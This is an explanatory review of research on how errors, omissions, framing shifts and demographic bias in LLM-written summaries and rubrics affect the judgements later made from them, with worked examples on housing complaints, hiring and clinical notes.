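# Errors and bias in LLM-generated summaries, rubrics and contrastive responses, and their effect on later judgements

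## What are intermediate artifacts, and how do their errors reach a later judgement?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, often work in pipelines. An intermediate artifact is text that a model generates in a pipeline for a later model call or a person to use. Document summaries are the most familiar kind, but models also write scoring rubrics and invent pairs of answers, one good and one bad. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for texts such as the résumé summaries that hiring systems pass to recruiters or other AI systems. A downstream judgement is any score, choice or decision that relies on an artifact. If the artifact is wrong, the judgement can be wrong too, even when the judging step works as intended.

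As a hypothetical example, a tenant complains to a housing ombudsman that her landlord left a leak unrepaired. The file contains forty pages of letters, phone logs and inspection notes. A model condenses it to one page, and no later step uses the original file. A second call to the model writes a list of questions asking whether the landlord inspected within fourteen days of the first report, made the electrics safe and answered her letters. A third call uses the one-page summary to answer each question yes or no, then turns the answers into a score. A caseworker upholds the complaint if the score is low.

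The third call is an LLM judge, a language model that scores a response or chooses between responses. The response here is a landlord's conduct, but in most of the research it is a chatbot's answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single response a mark, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

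The list of questions is a rubric, and each item on it is a criterion. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey, trace rubrics to educational measurement and give them four properties: the criteria are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to checking one at a time. A simple way to get a score out of a rubric is to average. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, write it as

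s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K,

where K is the number of criteria and each v, in the yes-or-no case, is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Under this rule a trivial criterion weighs as much as a vital one. Rubrics work with pairs as well: in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) the judge gives each of two candidates a pass or fail on every criterion and also picks the better candidate on each.

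A few more terms come from model training. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one; researchers often call the two "chosen" and "rejected". Developers train a reward model on preference pairs to score new responses, often in order to train another model. Synthetic contrastive responses are responses that a model writes so that one is better than another. *RubricRAG* (2026), for example, used people's answers to health questions as the good responses and had an LLM write the bad ones.

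One artifact can be used to produce another. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a chosen and a rejected response and has it write the criteria that explain the difference. The equivalent prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) turns whatever the better response does well and the worse one lacks into a "Critical" criterion. This is sensible as long as the better response is right, but if it contains a confident mistake that the worse one avoids, that mistake can become a requirement in the rubric.

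### The kinds of fault

If the tenant first reported the leak on 12 March, a date of 12 May in the summary is a false claim. The summary might also include a claim that she refused to let a plumber in, when nothing in the forty pages supports or contradicts it. That claim is unsupported, though it could be true. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of claim.

An omission is harder to see. If the summary leaves out the inspector's note about water near the fuse box, every remaining sentence can still be accurate, and a reader who has only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Omissions can also do more damage than inventions. *Prompt2DAG* (2025), a study of models that turn written requests into data-processing pipelines, found that failed runs had more elements missing from an early analysis, while the number of invented elements was barely related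 to whether a run succeeded. This result covers one kind of pipeline and may not hold for case files. *Rubricon* (2026) mentions that generated rubrics also omit dimensions, and that they can include criteria that are generic, muddled together or irrelevant.

Framing means tone, emphasis and evaluative wording. "She reported the leak four times" and "she complained repeatedly" can describe the same four phone calls, and someone who checks the summary fact by fact will pass either version. Nghiem and colleagues therefore separate the factual sentences of a summary from the evaluative ones before they look for bias.

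Any of these faults can introduce group bias, which takes two forms. With directional bias, one group consistently does better or worse. With symmetric instability, scores change when only a name or group marker changes, but no group does better overall. Suppose the tenant's file scores 6 under one name and 7 under another, while the next file scores 7 under the first name and 6 under the second. The group averages match, so comparing them would not reveal the problem, but the name could still decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off. Nghiem and colleagues report this kind of instability in simulated hiring decisions.

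Some artifacts have harmful content. A summary that puts damp walls down to "the way these families cook" repeats a stereotype and presents it to the caseworker as a finding. A rubric for a health chatbot might give credit for "states a specific dose without hedging", and so reward an answer that should have sent the user to a doctor. Such criteria can look reasonable. For one of their tests, Yang and colleagues had a model write "plausible but harmful" additions to sound rubrics.

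### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

"Hallucination" can mean content that the source doesn't support or content that is false, and the two differ more often than one might expect. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses the first meaning and counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. The paper calls a hallucination intrinsic when the model misrepresents material from the document, such as changing 12 March to 12 May, and extrinsic when it adds material from outside, such as a plumber the document never mentions. A hallucination by this definition can still be true. In summarising an article about a London mayoral race, one model added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. The same one-line summary also named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does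 not exist.

*FaithBench* (2024) counts a true statement as a hallucination if it contradicts the source passage. In its example, the passage states that water has a smell, so "water is odorless" is a hallucination.

Other researchers use "hallucination" for falsehoods about the world, whatever the input was. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that every use of the term depends on three choices, usually unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, even if someone who works on open-ended question answering might not.

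A summary in a pipeline has to put faithfulness first, even to the file's mistakes, because the judge reads it in place of the file. If the inspector wrote down the wrong flat number and the model corrects it without flagging the change, the summary gives the right number, but the judge can't see that the inspection record is unreliable.

Faithfulness fits the other artifacts less well. A rubric usually has no source document, and the test of a criterion is whether it picks out better answers. *RubricRAG* nevertheless measures "hallucinations" in rubrics, defined as generated criteria that match nothing in a reference rubric. This measure counts a good criterion against the model if the reference lacks it. For invented answers, it matters both whether their facts are correct and whether the response marked as better really is better.

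### From artifact to verdict

An error in a summary leads most directly to a wrong verdict when the judge cannot see the source. Suppose the landlord inspected on 20 May. Counting from 12 May, the mistaken date in the summary, he took eight days and meets the fourteen-day criterion. Counting from the correct date, 12 March, he took sixty-nine days and fails it. The judge sees only the summary, so it reasons correctly from the wrong date. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, the file has dropped out of the judge's view. Even a careful judge cannot recover the right date unless the summary contradicts itself somewhere.

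A faulty artifact can still mislead a judge who has the original file, because the judge may give the correct information in the file too little weight. Psychologists call the influence of a first figure or impression on later estimates anchoring, and a judge may anchor on an artifact in the same way. If the summary at the top describes "a difficult tenant", her fourth phone call can look like harassment, though without the summary it would look like a fourth report of a leak.

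A faulty rubric, by contrast, changes what counts as good. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a study of safety evaluation, a model writes a separate rubric for each prompt. The judge's only instruction is that rubric, filled in with the prompt, the response and the safety category, so the rubric alone defines "unsafe" for the judge. A rubric can also mislead when each of its criteria looks reasonable. Yang and colleagues describe a question whose correct answer is "Canberra", graded on one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style meets two criteria and beats a correct answer in the wrong style, which meets only one, even though the judge has marked every criterion correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that defining what a judge attends to also permits it to ignore everything else.

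A rubric's wording may have a subtler effect on the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests for this by training a classifier to predict the judge's pass or fail from the rubric's text alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the rubric partly determined the verdict before anyone answered the question.

Sometimes a fault in an artifact does not affect the verdict. The judge may detect that the dates are inconsistent, or correct the fault using information from its training. The fault may also be irrelevant to the rubric, as when a summary gets the tenant's age wrong but the criteria concern inspections. A slanted phrase may even push the score in the same direction as the full file would have. Wrong verdicts therefore have to be measured directly, because the number of faults in an artifact does not reliably indicate how many there will be.

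### One judge, then five

The arithmetic needs three numbers. The ones that follow are illustrative and come from no study. A judge reaches the right verdict 90% of the time when the artifact is sound and 40% of the time when it is faulty, and 15% of artifacts are faulty. Its overall accuracy is

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.825,

or 82.5%. Anyone who tests this judge on clean summaries only will report 90%.

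The missing 7.5 points are the fault rate multiplied by the gap between the two accuracies (0.15 × 0.50), so reducing either one recovers some of the loss. Halving the fault rate raises overall accuracy to 86.25%, as does raising the judge's accuracy on faulty artifacts from 40% to 65%. Improving the judge only on sound artifacts could raise overall accuracy to at most 91%. For a yes-or-no verdict, 40% is worse than chance, which means the faulty artifacts are steering the judge towards the wrong answer. An omission that merely left the judge guessing would give 50% accuracy on those cases and 84% overall.

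Measured figures of this sort are scarce. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found no study in its field that had quantified how errors carry over from one judging stage to the next. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reports a comparison from its own construction. In one of its two checking paths, a later step had an error rate of 31% after clean earlier steps and 47% after faulty ones. The pattern matches the invented example, but the gap is narrower. Faulty inputs accounted for less than 16% of the later errors (measured in words), because most inputs were clean and the later step made many mistakes even on those. In the invented example, the share is about half. A bad artifact adds to the errors a judge makes on its own, and which source matters more depends on the pipeline.

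A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Five judges who all work from one summary do not err independently, because they share the summary's mistakes.

The table below extends the illustration to larger juries. It assumes that judges err independently once the summary is fixed. In the last column, each judge gets a separate summary, and the faults in those summaries are also independent, which is optimistic if the same model writes them all.

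| Judges voting | Majority accuracy, one shared summary | Majority accuracy, separate summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| 9 | 88.9% | 98.9% |

In the shared column, voting helps only on cases with a sound summary. A single judge is wrong on 17.5% of all cases, with 8.5 points coming from cases with a sound summary and 9.0 from cases with a faulty one. A vote of five judges cuts the 8.5 points to 0.7 but raises the 9.0 to 10.2. When the summary is faulty, each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong, so the majority is wrong even more often (68% of the time). Beyond seven judges, overall accuracy falls towards 85%, the share of summaries that are sound.

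*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proved that when all jurors rely on the same body of evidence, and each is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would, the probability of a correct majority converges, as jurors are added, to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The 2002 working version gives the example of a hair that the wind carries from an innocent person to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to agree on what the hair suggests, but does not correct the misleading evidence.

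Real panels probably do worse than the table shows, because it is optimistic to assume that judges otherwise err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on short reasoning problems, with the full text available to every model, and found that their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families under a shared prompt does not by itself restore independence. A faulty summary shared by all the judges adds another source of correlated error.

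Unanimous agreement among judges doesn't protect against a faulty summary either. In the illustration, when all five judges agree on a wrong verdict, the summary is faulty more than 999 times in 1,000. All five can be quite sure that the landlord inspected within eight days, and a sixth judge given the same page would probably agree. A single reader with the full forty pages could check this by finding the date of the first report.

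## How do generated summaries depart from their sources?

Any summary leaves things out and rewords what it keeps. A summary is flawed if it adds claims, drops the qualifiers from a conclusion, misses something important or changes the tone. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where summarisation tools are already in use. *OmitEHR* (2026) lists tools from Stanford, Penn Medicine and the records company Epic.

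### Added claims

The claims a summary adds are often reasonable guesses. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a test on simulated primary care records, one AI summary reported a decision to raise a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control", which is the usual reason for a higher dose. The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the first one, and the blood test that could have shown worsening control hadn't been done yet.

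Summaries can also add to a source by reporting a possibility as something that happened. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* covers 31 summaries of calls about heart attack patients. Several times, a doctor mentioned a drug that the team had considered or had ready, and the summary listed it as given. Two of the summaries put events in the wrong order.

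Training a model on human summaries can make it add more unsupported statements. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on summaries by clinicians. The fine-tuned model produced 57 hallucinations on the test set, nearly twice as many as the untuned model, and most were conditions, procedures and medications that the source did not support. This is likely because clinicians know things about a patient that are not in the notes, so a model that imitates them learns to make unsupported statements. Preference training guided by a hallucination detector reduced the count to 15.

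Human summaries are an imperfect baseline because they can contain hallucinations too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites several studies in which model summaries contained fewer hallucinations than human ones. These results have helped persuade some people that LLMs have largely solved summarisation.

### Lost qualifiers

One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary leaves out the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo, and adds the word "safe" to the conclusion.

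The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were widely used in January 2024, and the other six were newer and tested in March 2025.

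Two coders marked a text's conclusion as "generalised" if it had at least one of three features:

- a generic claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the sample
- a recommendation to act.

All other conclusions counted as "restricted". A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). Summaries were compared with the wording of the source, so a broader claim counted as a departure even if the evidence would have justified it. Even a change of tense counted, as when a model turned "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats into "does not significantly increase" them, though this is a much milder change than the one to the dulaglutide trial.

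Across all models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The gap was wider for full articles, which only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised. The odds for their summaries were 6.72 times those for the articles and 4.85 times (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) those for summaries of the same articles that specialists wrote for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. Other human writers, such as university press officers, might generalise more often.

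An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages behind it. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions (odds of 0.25), compared with 89 of Llama 3.3's 100 summaries (odds of about 8.1). The odds ratio is therefore 32, or 39 in the paper's adjusted analysis, but generalised conclusions were only about four and a half times as common in the summaries. The table gives the counts for medical abstracts, with a plain request for a summary and with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

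| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The instruction to be accurate made generalised conclusions more likely for every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether this resembles telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test the idea. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

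They also conclude that Claude models did not overgeneralise significantly and that newer models tended to do worse. The first conclusion depends on a small difference. ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 generalised conclusions, counts as significantly different from the abstracts (p = 0.047), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40, does not (p = 0.064). Neither result is significant at the paper's own corrected threshold of 0.025. The evidence on newer models is mixed. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did much worse than their predecessors, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The trend may not have continued after March 2025.

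### Omission and uneven coverage

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) found that a typical failure in LLM summaries of lawsuits is to give the filing date, the parties and the claims but omit that the case settled. The study had 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, summarise the documents from 100 civil rights cases, most of them filed in 2025. The longest case ran to about 512,000 tokens, or roughly 380,000 words. An LLM then looked for 26 kinds of information, such as remedies sought, in each model's summary and in a legal expert's summary of the same case, and compared the results.

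Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its summaries contained 55.3% of the information in the experts' summaries (recall), and 66.6% of the information in its summaries matched the experts' (precision). Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points above recall, so Dou and colleagues conclude that the models omit more than they invent. The models left information out even though the prompt defined all 26 items. They handled filing dates well but often missed settlements and related cases.

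Precision was 66.6%, but probably less than a third of the content was invented, because a correct fact also counts against the model if the expert chose to leave it out.

Summaries got worse as cases got longer, with Gemini's combined score falling by about 10% between the shortest and longest cases. Some other models could not take in the longest files, so the researchers cut off the end of each document, which removed some of the information. When a model instead extracted the items one by one from chunks of the documents, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. Models can evidently find many of these facts but leave them out when they write the whole summary at once.

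Coverage can also favour one part of the source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested whether summaries lean towards the opening, which they call primacy bias. They split each source into thirds and used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to measure how similar the summary was to each third. For n summaries, the primacy score is

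ψ = (1/n) Σ I(bᵢ > mᵢ + 0.05),

where bᵢ and mᵢ are the similarity of summary i to the beginning and the middle of its source, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. In other words, ψ is the share of summaries that resemble the beginning noticeably more than the middle.

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini, all small or already dated in 2025. They summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Scores averaged 5.94% and ranged from 4.0% to 7.6%. Some of this may be harmless, since the start of an interview will naturally resemble the summary if it introduces the subject.

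### Changed framing

In one of the Amazon reviews, a buyer calls a tablet "fun" and "useful", praises its speed and apps, complains about its storage and battery life, and ends by saying they returned it. GPT-3.5's summary covers the praise in half a sentence and the drawbacks in the rest. Every statement in the summary is accurate, but a classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative.

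Alessa and colleagues measured such shifts by having GPT-4o-mini label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing score is the share of pairs whose labels differ:

φ = (1/n) Σ I(source labelᵢ ≠ summary labelᵢ).

On average, 21.86% of summaries changed the tone of the source text. The rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini on reviews, and from 21.9% to 26.2% on interviews. Most shifts were toward neutral, most commonly from positive in reviews and from negative in interviews. No model turned more than 2.2% of texts from negative to positive, or more than 1.8% from positive to negative.

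Part of that 21.86% is probably noise. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings for 92% of reviews. If its errors were independent, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one wrong label, which is as much as Llama 3 8B's whole score on reviews. The true noise is probably lower, because the classifier may misread a review and its summary in the same way, and star ratings are a rough guide to tone.

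The paper tests 18 mitigations, 15 of them for summaries, and none works in every case. All 15 reduced framing changes in Phi-3-mini's summaries of reviews, the best of them from 34.5% to 22.5%, but all 15 increased framing changes in Llama 3.2 3B's summaries of the same reviews. Prompting the model to be an unbiased summariser reduced framing changes in summaries of interviews by about one percentage point for each of the three models that received the prompt. Llama 3 8B's best result on reviews came from making negative words less likely during generation, which reduced framing changes from 14.5% to 13.6%.

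Primacy was harder to fix. Only one of 90 combinations of method, model and dataset lowered the score. In that case, Mirostat decoding, which adjusts the randomness as the model writes, reduced Phi-3-mini's score on reviews from 5.4% to 4.2%. Giving each third of the source an equal share of the summary made Llama 3 8B's summaries more similar to every part of the reviews, but its primacy score still rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. With the "unbiased summariser" prompt, it rose to 22.9%.

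The paper's abstract also reports hallucinations in 57.33% of cases. This figure comes from a test in which models judged whether news items about events after their training data ended were true or false, so it doesn't measure errors in summaries. The other three mitigations were for this task. The best, making the model state its confidence, raised the share of true and false pairs in which Phi-3-mini judged both items correctly from 8% to 29%, though Llama 3 8B's share fell from 21% to 19%.

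### The same care notes for a man and a woman

Framing and omission matter more if they depend on who the file is about. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether summaries differ by gender, using 617 notes from a London local authority in which social workers described the needs of older people. Llama 3 tidied each note and then wrote a second version with only the gender changed. Rickman left out notes where gender mattered to the content, such as a history of mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentence or word counts did not match. Google's Gemma 7B, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the older BART and T5 then summarised both versions at six length limits.

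Gemma's summaries described men and women differently. They used physical health terms 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and mental health terms 3,623 times for men and 3,351 for women. "Disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 uses, against 478 for men), often in statements that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. Summaries about women also tended to describe the document instead of the person, with openings such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

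These differences came mainly from what Gemma left out or softened. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses in the four models' 29,616 summaries. Gemma's summaries were also more negative in tone for men, but this could work in their favour, because care goes to people according to need and the summaries described men's illnesses more plainly.

Rickman found no significant gender difference in tone, themes or individual words for Llama 3, though these measures could miss subtler differences. BART and T5 showed some differences, but fewer than Gemma. Because the models' output is partly random, a single pair of sentences is weak evidence, and the finding of gender differences in Gemma's summaries relies on the totals. A repeat with about 400 synthetic notes gave similar results for Gemma and Llama 3.

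Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found almost no group bias in summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background in 70 short requests for things like loans and visas. After the model summarised each request, they masked the demographic words and had the model approve or refuse the request from the summary alone. The decisions differed significantly only for one age group in GPT-3.5's English summaries, possibly by chance. When the same models decided on the original requests, they favoured women, younger people and African-American applicants. The requests were about 120 words long, so the models had little to select from, and longer case notes may leave more room for bias. As with the Amazon reviews, the summaries were more neutral in tone than the originals.

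### Why the rates cannot be compared

Published hallucination rates for clinical text range from under 2% to over a third. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or management. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23–25% for reports on stroke procedures. Most of those errors were about which blood vessel the doctors had treated or on which side.

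Much of the variation in reported hallucination rates comes from how studies define hallucination. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the company Augnito had an LLM judge check notes written from 100 consultations. When the judge flagged anything not explicitly stated in the conversation, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable medical inferences, the rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. In the second setup, the judge could also consult medical references and look for evidence in every section of the note, so the change in definition may not explain the whole drop.

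There are reasons to use either definition. If a patient describes burning stomach pain after months of daily ibuprofen, a doctor would expect to see "likely peptic ulcer" in the note. But a later reader who has only the note can't tell whether the doctor or the model reached that diagnosis. The raters of the heart attack calls used the strict definition and marked unstated diagnoses as hallucinations, even when those diagnoses followed from what the doctors had said.

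Studies also sort errors differently. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counts inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, and *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* separates unsupported statements from contradictions. *Trial Files* calls all these errors hallucinations, but checks only seven features of a clinical trial, such as sample size. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, infer hallucination from low overlap between a summary and the abstract instead of counting errors. This measure rewards copying and can penalise a correct paraphrase.

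Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that 36% of 30-sentence notes contained at least one. Omission rates depend even more on how they are measured, because someone has to decide what belonged in the summary. The newborn-care study counts any listed field that has evidence in the record but is missing from the summary. *CARE* (2026) counts a source sentence only if it is important and the summary doesn't cover it, and *OmitEHR* learns what is important from what clinicians included in past discharge summaries.

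Even with an agreed definition and unit, the measured hallucination rate depends on who does the counting. In one set of 228 summary sentences in *CARE*, one clinician marked 12 (5.3%) as hallucinated and another marked 6 (2.6%), and they agreed on only 4.

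## Do distorted summaries change the decisions made from them?

The most direct test is to keep a case the same, vary its summary and see whether the decision changes. Nghiem and colleagues did this on a large scale for hiring, using language models both to write the summaries and to judge the applicants. The experiments with people are smaller and mostly concern shopping. The evidence from medicine is mainly about errors in the summaries, so we can only infer their effect on treatment.

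### One résumé under eight names

Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 synthetic résumés covering 232 job titles. The career paths came from a dataset of anonymised real résumés, and the job descriptions came word for word from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The researchers paired each résumé with three real job postings and made eight copies that differed only in the applicant's name. Each name suggested a man or a woman who was White (Schwartz), Black (Washington), Hispanic (Vazquez) or Asian (Yang). Any difference between the summaries within a group of eight therefore had to come from the name or from randomness in the model.

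Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B) summarised every copy twice, with different random seeds, to show how much a summary changes when the input stays the same. This produced 982,656 summaries, and 928,568 remained after the researchers removed those in the wrong format and any groups that were no longer complete.

Every summary had four sentences. The first three could only report facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The models had instructions to call the applicant "they" and to leave out sensitive attributes. Of the summaries, 99.6% omitted the first name, and none gave a surname.

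Changing the name made little difference to the three factual sentences. The average tone of the whole summary differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The differences were in the fourth sentence, which the researchers scored for agency, or how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes charge. For one applicant for chief executive, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's. A classifier scored the woman's sentence 0.08 for agency and the man's 0.90. Many readers would struggle to say which is the better reference, so the scores may exaggerate the difference.

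Large shifts like this were uncommon. To test whether names caused them, the researchers first found the gap in agency that only 5% of same-name reruns exceeded. They then counted how often changing the name produced a larger gap. For Gemma, this happened nearly 10% of the time between the most affected pairs of groups, such as Asian men and White women. For GPT-4o-mini, it never happened more than about 5.3% of the time, so changing the name had hardly more effect than running the model again.

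### Judging the résumé, one sentence or the full summary

In the hiring simulation, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini judged each applicant's fit for the job on a scale of 1 to 10. Each score was based on the résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary, and each condition had 5,000 groups of eight. The table below covers summaries by Gemma, whose evaluative sentences varied most with the applicant's name.

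The range is the gap between the highest and lowest of a group's eight scores. The flip rate assumes that an applicant needs a score of 6 to pass. If k of the eight names pass, the flip rate for that group is

k(8 − k) / 28,

which is the share of the 28 possible pairs of names in which one applicant passes and the other fails. If six names pass and two fail, for example, the flip rate is 12/28, or 43%.

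| Judge | Judged from | Mean range | Groups with any difference | Groups with a gap of 2 or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 47.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 57.1% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 40.2% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 27.2% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 43.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
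| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 32.2% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges had only the evaluative sentence, gaps of two points or more were about two and a half times as common as when they had the résumé. The flip rate rose by more than half for GPT-4o-mini and more than tripled for Gemma. These are measured changes in decisions, but models made all the decisions. Disagreements were larger where the wording differed more, but differences in agency and subjectivity together explained only 9% of the variation in disagreements for GPT-4o-mini and 17% for Gemma.

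Decisions based on the full summary were about as stable as those based on the résumé. GPT-4o-mini's flipped slightly less often with the summary, and Gemma's slightly more often. The factual sentences seem to have made the decisions more stable, so the finding that summaries destabilise hiring applies mainly to a reader who reads only the verdict at the end.

### Why a comparison of group averages finds nothing

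When the judges read the résumés, they favoured some groups over others. GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Hispanic women an average of 5.66 for fit and White men 5.50, a small but statistically significant difference. When it read Gemma's evaluative sentences instead, the gap between the highest and lowest group fell from 0.17 points to 0.04, and with Gemma's full summaries it fell to 0.02, neither of which was significant. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that evaluative summaries replace directional bias with symmetric instability.

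Directional bias probably disappeared because the summaries almost never included a name, so the judge had little sign of which group an applicant belonged to. Masked demographic words may likewise explain why Huijzer and Chen found almost no group bias. The instability remains because the name has already influenced the summary's wording before the judge reads it.

A standard fairness audit compares demographic groups, so it would find almost nothing wrong with the evaluative sentences. Even where the wording varied most, no race or gender scored highest or lowest more often than chance would predict. To find the problem, an auditor would have to run the same applicant under several names and compare those scores.

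A much larger effect, unrelated to names, is that the summaries scored higher on average than the résumés. GPT-4o-mini gave the résumés about 5.6 for fit, but gave the full summaries 7.0 if Gemma had written them and 7.8 if GPT-4o-mini had. With a pass mark of 6, the average applicant would fail on the résumé and pass on the summary. Part of the reason may be that the summary's fourth sentence has to explain how the applicant's experience fits the job, which invites a favourable answer. This cannot be the whole reason, because that sentence alone scored lower than the full summary (6.3 and 6.9).

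If every applicant's score rose by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, but an employer with a fixed pass mark would interview many more people. The higher scores may also partly explain why decisions flipped less often with the full summary, because decisions rarely flip when scores are well above 6, even if the judge's scores vary as much as before. However, decisions still flipped more often with the evaluative sentence than with the full summary at pass marks from 4 to 8.

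### When the facts and the slant appear together

The factual sentences did not completely cancel out the effect of the evaluative one. Nghiem and colleagues looked separately at the tenth of groups whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency. When GPT-4o-mini judged Gemma's full summaries, 15.2% of these groups had gaps of two points or more, compared with 7.2% when it judged the résumés and 33.9% when it judged the evaluative sentence alone.

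The researchers call this anchoring. It was much weaker in summaries by GPT-4o-mini, where 7.8% of the most variable groups had such gaps, compared with 5.7% for the résumés. The same pattern would also appear if the judge treated the fourth sentence as one more piece of evidence, without giving it undue weight.

### Running the summary twice

Many of the summaries that changed with the name also changed between runs with the same name. Nghiem and colleagues identified groups in which a different name caused a large shift in the agency or subjectivity of the summary's evaluative sentence. Depending on the model and the measure, 72% to 88% of these groups also had a large shift between two runs with the same name, compared with 18% to 21% of all groups. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for hiring scores.

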